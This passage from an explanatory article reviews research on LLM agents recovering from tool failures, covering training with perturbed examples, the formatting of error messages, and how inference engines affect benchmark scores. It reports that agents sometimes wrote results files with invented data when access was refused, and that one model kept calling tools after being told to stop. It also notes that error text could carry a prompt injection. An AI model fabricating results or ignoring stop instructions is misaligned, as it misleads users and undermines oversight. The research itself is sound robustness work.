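| None beyond the standard model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Clean examples (ToolRL) | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Half perturbed | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| All perturbed | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Compared with clean training, perturbed training helped most with misleading names and costs, although the model still got more than two thirds of those tasks wrong. Perturbed training made no difference when the list contained an extra wrong tool, usually one with the same name as the right tool. Zhou and colleagues suspect the model is too small to learn to tell the two tools apart.

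The improvement after tool errors is more surprising, because the model was never trained on them. *When Simulation Lies*, a conference abstract, reports that the method closed about 27% of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy after an error. The researchers attribute this to persistence, and the counts support that explanation. Out of 1,194 tests, the number with no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while the number with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462, so the model mainly learned to keep calling. The grader gives credit for a retry even after a refused login, so its scores can't show whether the model also learned when retrying makes sense.

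About half of this gain also only made up for an apparent loss from clean training, which had lowered post-error accuracy from 37.1% to 32.3%. Accuracy fell by less in the two other models that Zhou and colleagues tested before and after ToolRL. A model that only learned to imitate clean examples did far worse, with a post-error accuracy of about 2%, so clean training can evidently leave an agent almost unable to recover.

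*PALADIN* (2025), an earlier project on tool failures, trained agents on examples that include recovery steps. It describes an agent trained only on successful runs as effective when nothing goes wrong but unable to recover from failures. Its other baselines include an agent trained on pairs of errors and corrections.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how far training on one group of perturbations transfers to another. Training on reworded text and extra tools raised accuracy under misleading names and costs from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading names and costs raised it to 30.3%, so training on the other perturbations gave a little over a third of that gain. If NoisyAgent transfers similarly, its advantage would be much smaller under noise absent from its training, but the two methods differ too much to assume this.

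ToolRL-DR and NoisyAgent differ in whether training needs clean examples. ToolRL-DR worked well without any, whereas NoisyAgent failed when every attempt was noisy. The tasks in *AgentRobustBench* need only one correct call, so the model probably still succeeded often enough to learn from perturbed examples. In a long conversation with noise throughout, an untrained agent may rarely succeed.

### The same error in a different place

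Training isn't always the most effective remedy. In Bench2Robust, adding recovery notes to the prompt helped Qwen3-4B more than training did.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested a smaller change. For each of 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, they kept the fault the same and varied how the model received the error message.

Suppose the lookup of reservation WUNA5K fails with "service unavailable". The model normally receives this message as the tool's reply. The researchers could add a sentence to this reply advising that the failure is temporary and a retry should work. They could also remove the failed call from the conversation and describe it in a note at the end of the user's message, with or without the advice.

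In their first study, eight models each faced 60 scenarios with a temporary error, a fixable error and a permanent one. The right response is to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one. The table shows how often, in percent, six of the models responded correctly to temporary and permanent errors.

| Model | Temporary: usual | Usual + advice | Note | Note + advice | Permanent: usual | Usual + advice | Note | Note + advice |
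|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 55 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Qwen3-8B never retried after the usual error message but always did after the note, even when the note had no advice and added no information about the error, so it was clearly able to retry. Without advice, the note also made it call the tool again after many permanent errors, when it should have stopped. For this model and Qwen2.5-7B, the note seems to have encouraged another call whatever the error was. Adding advice solved this problem, but the advice states the right action, so the models could get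 perfect scores by following it without diagnosing the fault.

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and kept calling tools after permanent errors. An instruction not to call any tool again had no effect in 60 attempts. When the researchers kept the failed call in the conversation and put the instruction in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 attempts.

A second study confirmed this with a larger model. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the usual message, after 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and after 100% when the note came in a new message following the failed call. For models outside the Llama family, whether the note replaced the failed call or followed it made almost no difference on average. Both models tested on failures inserted into real coding sessions responded correctly 34 percentage points more often with the new message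 than with the usual one, but their rates with the new message were still only 56% and 58%.

#### Effects on whole tasks

Woo and colleagues then built the new message into an inference engine, the program that runs a model and formats its conversations. The engine had to recognise errors by itself. On ToolMaze tasks with visible errors, this change raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for three smaller models and 10.5 points for two larger ones. After temporary errors, the smaller models' pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On tasks without faults, their pass rate hardly changed.

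The engine gave the right advice for only about 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors, and no advice for most of the others. With advice based on the known type of each injected fault instead, the pass rate was another 17 to 19 points higher. Many of the original failures were therefore avoidable, at least by ToolMaze's rules. These rules require the model to call a tool again after a temporary fault and to stop after a permanent one, which is what the advice recommends.

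The engine's messages made no measurable difference on the 24 tasks from Kraishan's study. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step often isn't enough to change the final state of a long task.

They also tried the engine with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service. When the service refused access with the new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the new message, two models reported the problem in 67% and 50% of runs, and wrote a results file with invented data in 33% and 50%. The test had only six tasks, but it suggests that a clearer message can prevent some fabrication.

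Clearer error messages can't help with a silent failure unless a program detects the failure first. Woo and colleagues cite work by Panthi and Abdelfattah in which a monitor checked tool results and attached a notice that named the problem and the tools available for recovery. This raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

The new message's advice to retry can lead to duplicate bookings or payments. The message also copies the tool's error text into the user's part of the conversation, where the model may treat it as more authoritative. An attacker who controls the tool could therefore use the error text for prompt injection.

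### A score for the model and its software

A robustness score depends on both the model and the software around it. In the table above, Llama-3.1-8B scores 98% on temporary errors with the usual message and Qwen3-8B scores 0%, but both score 100% with the note. A benchmark that used only one format could show a large gap between the models or no gap at all, depending on the format.

The inference engine can affect an agent's pass rate even when no tool fails. Woo and colleagues ran the same compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B on fault-free ToolMaze tasks with two engines. It passed 82% with their own engine and 24% with the widely used llama.cpp. Elsewhere in the study, llama.cpp failed to parse some of a smaller Llama model's tool calls, and two other engines rejected that model's conversation history. With Woo and colleagues' own engine, Qwen3-32B's tool calls often broke off when a folder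 name contained Korean characters, which at first made the new error message look harmful.

Benchmarks should therefore publish the exact text that the model receives after each kind of fault, and state which engine they used and whether any software retries calls automatically. Ideally, they would also test each model with at least two message formats. If a model fails with one and recovers with the other, the failure is partly due to the software, and the operator may be able to fix it without retraining the model.
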